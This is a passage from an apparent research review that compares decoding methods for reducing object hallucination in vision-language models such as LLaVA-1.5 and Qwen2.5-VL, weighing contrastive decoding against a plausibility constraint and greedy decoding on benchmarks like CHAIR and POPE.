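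The case is weaker against self-introspective decoding, which scored 69.1%, and instruction contrastive decoding, which scored 63.9%. Bendre and colleagues dismiss both partly because whether an answer was wrong explained less than 3% of the variation in the push. But only 7% of the answers were wrong, and with so few, even an AUROC of 69% corresponds to only about 3% of the variation if the pushes follow bell curves. Self-introspective decoding did separate the groups to some extent, but it used that signal poorly, because it pushed both groups towards "Yes" and pushed correct answers harder than wrong ones.

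These results all come from one 7-billion-parameter model answering yes/no questions about COCO images. Bendre and colleagues leave open whether they hold for larger models or for image captioning.

### Captions

For captions, the table shows how much each rule changed CHAIR-S relative to direct sampling, with β set to 0.1 wherever the constraint applies.

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5 | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL3 |
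|---|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | −0.2 | −2.4 | 0.0 |
| Self-introspective decoding | −5.6 | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Constraint alone | −4.0 | −7.7 | −3.8 |
| Greedy decoding | −7.4 | −8.4 | −4.1 |

On Qwen2.5-VL, the constraint alone lowered CHAIR-S to 23.5%, while visual contrastive decoding, which includes the same constraint, lowered it only to 28.8%, so adding the subtraction made the result worse. Self-introspective decoding on LLaVA-1.5 is the only case where a contrastive method beat the constraint alone, and greedy decoding beat both. With 500 images, most of these differences are within the margin of error, but Yin and colleagues found the same pattern in their CHAIR test. Under sampling, the constraint lowered CHAIR-S by 0.8 points, while visual contrastive decoding raised it by 2.6 points under sampling and 3.8 under greedy decoding.

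For the two newer models, the constraint achieved more than 90% of the advantage of greedy decoding. Bendre and colleagues attribute this to the constraint pushing the text towards what greedy decoding would write, but their own measurements show only a small shift in wording. On LLaVA-Bench, the constraint raised the overlap in distinct tokens between sampled and greedy answers from 37% to 43% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 40% to 42% for InternVL3. Most of the randomness in wording remained, yet most of the additional hallucination in the caption test disappeared. This suggests that the extra errors came mainly from tokens with less than a tenth of the top token's probability, and it is the best evidence in this dispute for blaming unlikely words.

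This finding doesn't hold for every model or task. On LLaVA-1.5, the constraint captured only 54% of greedy decoding's advantage in CHAIR-S. On LLaVA-Bench, which rates general answer quality, it captured 10% for LLaVA-1.5, 69% for Qwen2.5-VL and 27% for InternVL3. The finding also doesn't cover the hallucinations that remain under greedy decoding.

Min-p sampling, which uses the same cutoff, had the highest hallucination rate in the MMHal-Bench test by Chen and colleagues (the group that recommends greedy decoding). But the differences in that test were small enough to be due to chance, and min-p beat untruncated sampling in their larger test of caption quality, so the MMHal-Bench result gives little reason to doubt the CHAIR results.

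### Noise in place of the contrast

Bendre and colleagues also kept the constraint but replaced the difference between the two sets of scores with random noise of the same average size and spread. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S was 51.4% with noise and 57.2% with visual contrastive decoding. For self-introspective decoding, it was 51.5% with noise and 51.8% with the real method. Each figure is an average of three runs.

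In the comparison with visual contrastive decoding, the control's random noise typically multiplied or divided a token's odds by only about 1.5. The control was therefore close to a rerun of the constraint alone, which had scored 53.4%, and the randomness itself did not improve the captions. The experiment adds a direct comparison with the subtraction. Visual contrastive decoding ran the model a second time, with a noised image, to calculate its adjustments, yet they were worse than random ones. The experiment tested only LLaVA-1.5.

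### Contrast without the constraint

Because the constraint may hide what the subtraction does, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, measured the subtraction before any token was deleted, using 2,000 COCO images. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who recommend greedy decoding.) The first three of them have also developed a contrastive method themselves, *YARD* (2026), which creates its degraded input inside the language model.

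Each question offered five objects, one of them in the picture. The researchers checked whether the subtraction improved the true object's score relative to the average of the four absent ones. Only differences between scores affect the probabilities. If "fork" goes up by 1 and "mug" by 2, "fork" becomes less likely compared with "mug". Bendre and colleagues had counted how often the subtraction changed the scores of hallucinated words in captions, and found that it raised them more often than it lowered them. But when scores are compared, their averages favour self-introspective decoding, which raised real object words more than hallucinated ones in all three models.

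The *CONCOR* results for the smaller LLaVA-1.5 split the methods. The last column gives accuracy with sampling, which was 71.1% without any contrast.

| Method | Questions where the true object gained | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Visual contrastive decoding | 41.6% | 69.2% |
| Self-introspective decoding | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Instruction contrastive decoding | 93.6% | 77.5% |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% |

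AvisC (Attentional Vision Calibration) makes its degraded input by keeping the few visual tokens that receive unusually high attention and blanking out the rest. It favoured the true object in at least 92% of single-answer questions on the three other models tested. Instruction contrastive decoding was much less reliable, with a rate as low as 5.6% on the larger InstructBLIP.

Yin et al. and Bendre et al. seem to be right about visual contrastive decoding but too quick to generalize to all contrastive decoding methods. Still, the accuracy figures compare AvisC with sampling, so they don't show that it would beat greedy decoding. Subtraction can also have the same effect as lowering the temperature. If the model scores all the candidates equally on the degraded input, the usual formula doubles the original scores, which is equivalent to sampling at a temperature of 0.5.

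POPE allows a rough comparison. With AvisC and sampling, LLaVA-1.5 found 76.0% of present objects and gave a false "yes" to 7.0% of the questions about absent ones, both better than with direct sampling. Greedy decoding took half the computation and did at least as well with the same model on the same 9,000 COCO questions, where Yin and colleagues' results imply rates of 76.2% and 5.2%.

Success at picking the right object from a list also poorly predicted how well a method wrote captions. On AMBER, another benchmark of image descriptions, 48.0% of AvisC's descriptions contained a hallucination, compared with 46.4% for the baseline and 39.0% for self-introspective decoding. Chen and colleagues traced part of the problem to indirect snowballing. When the ordinary model continued an opening written with AvisC, the hallucination rate in the continuation was 23.3%, compared with 21.3% when it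 continued its own opening. They also found that the constraint reduced object hallucination in descriptions for all four methods.

### Methods that beat a stronger baseline

*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, calls them effective against hallucination and cites several contrastive ones. Whether that description fits the newest methods depends on what they are compared with.

*CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the original model with two degraded versions. One keeps only the least important visual tokens. The other has no image and also lacks the most important words of the prompt and of the caption so far, because late in a caption the text influences the model more than the image does. On LLaVA-1.5, CHAIR-S fell from 57.0% to 39.5%, and the captions named slightly more of the objects in the image.

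The baseline used top-p sampling and the method includes the plausibility constraint, so the 17.5-point drop combines the effect of contrastive decoding with that of cutting off unlikely words. But beam search, which usually hallucinates about as much as greedy decoding, scored 50.7% in the same test, leaving about 11 points of the drop that a deterministic rule would not explain. For LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, the drops were only 4.2 and 6.3 points, no more than Bendre and colleagues obtained on some models just by switching from direct sampling to greedy decoding.

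Another comparison suggests that the choice of degraded input matters. Using only the version without an image, Anand and colleagues removed either the most important words or the same number of random ones. CHAIR-S was 43.2% when they removed the important words and 50.7% when they removed random ones. If the constraint accounted for the whole gain, the two scores would have been similar. However, removing the important words also made the captions name fewer real objects (73.3% against 76.4%), so part of the difference may come from more cautious captions.

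The largest gain over a nearly greedy baseline comes from Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Decoding for Hallucination-Resistant Multimodal Large Language Models*. They sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which leaves unlikely words almost no chance of being chosen. Their method, COAD, lowered CHAIR-S on LLaVA-1.5 from 29.6% to 5.3%, while visual contrastive decoding raised it to 32.5%.

COAD fine-tunes a copy of the model to use an object detector's list of what is in the picture, then subtracts the original model's predictions from the copy's. The fine-tuned copy alone scored 10.8%, and the subtraction halved that score. COAD contrasts a model that has extra information about the image with one that doesn't, whereas visual contrastive decoding can only remove information.

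COAD's advantage may be smaller on other material, because Tan and colleagues both fine-tuned it and measured CHAIR on COCO images. In the example they show, its caption is also just over half as long as the original. On POPE, where length hardly matters, COAD raised accuracy by one point on the adversarial questions, half a point on the popular ones and not at all on the random ones. But on MMHal-Bench, which uses other images and more open-ended questions, the hallucination rate fell from 68% to 52%.
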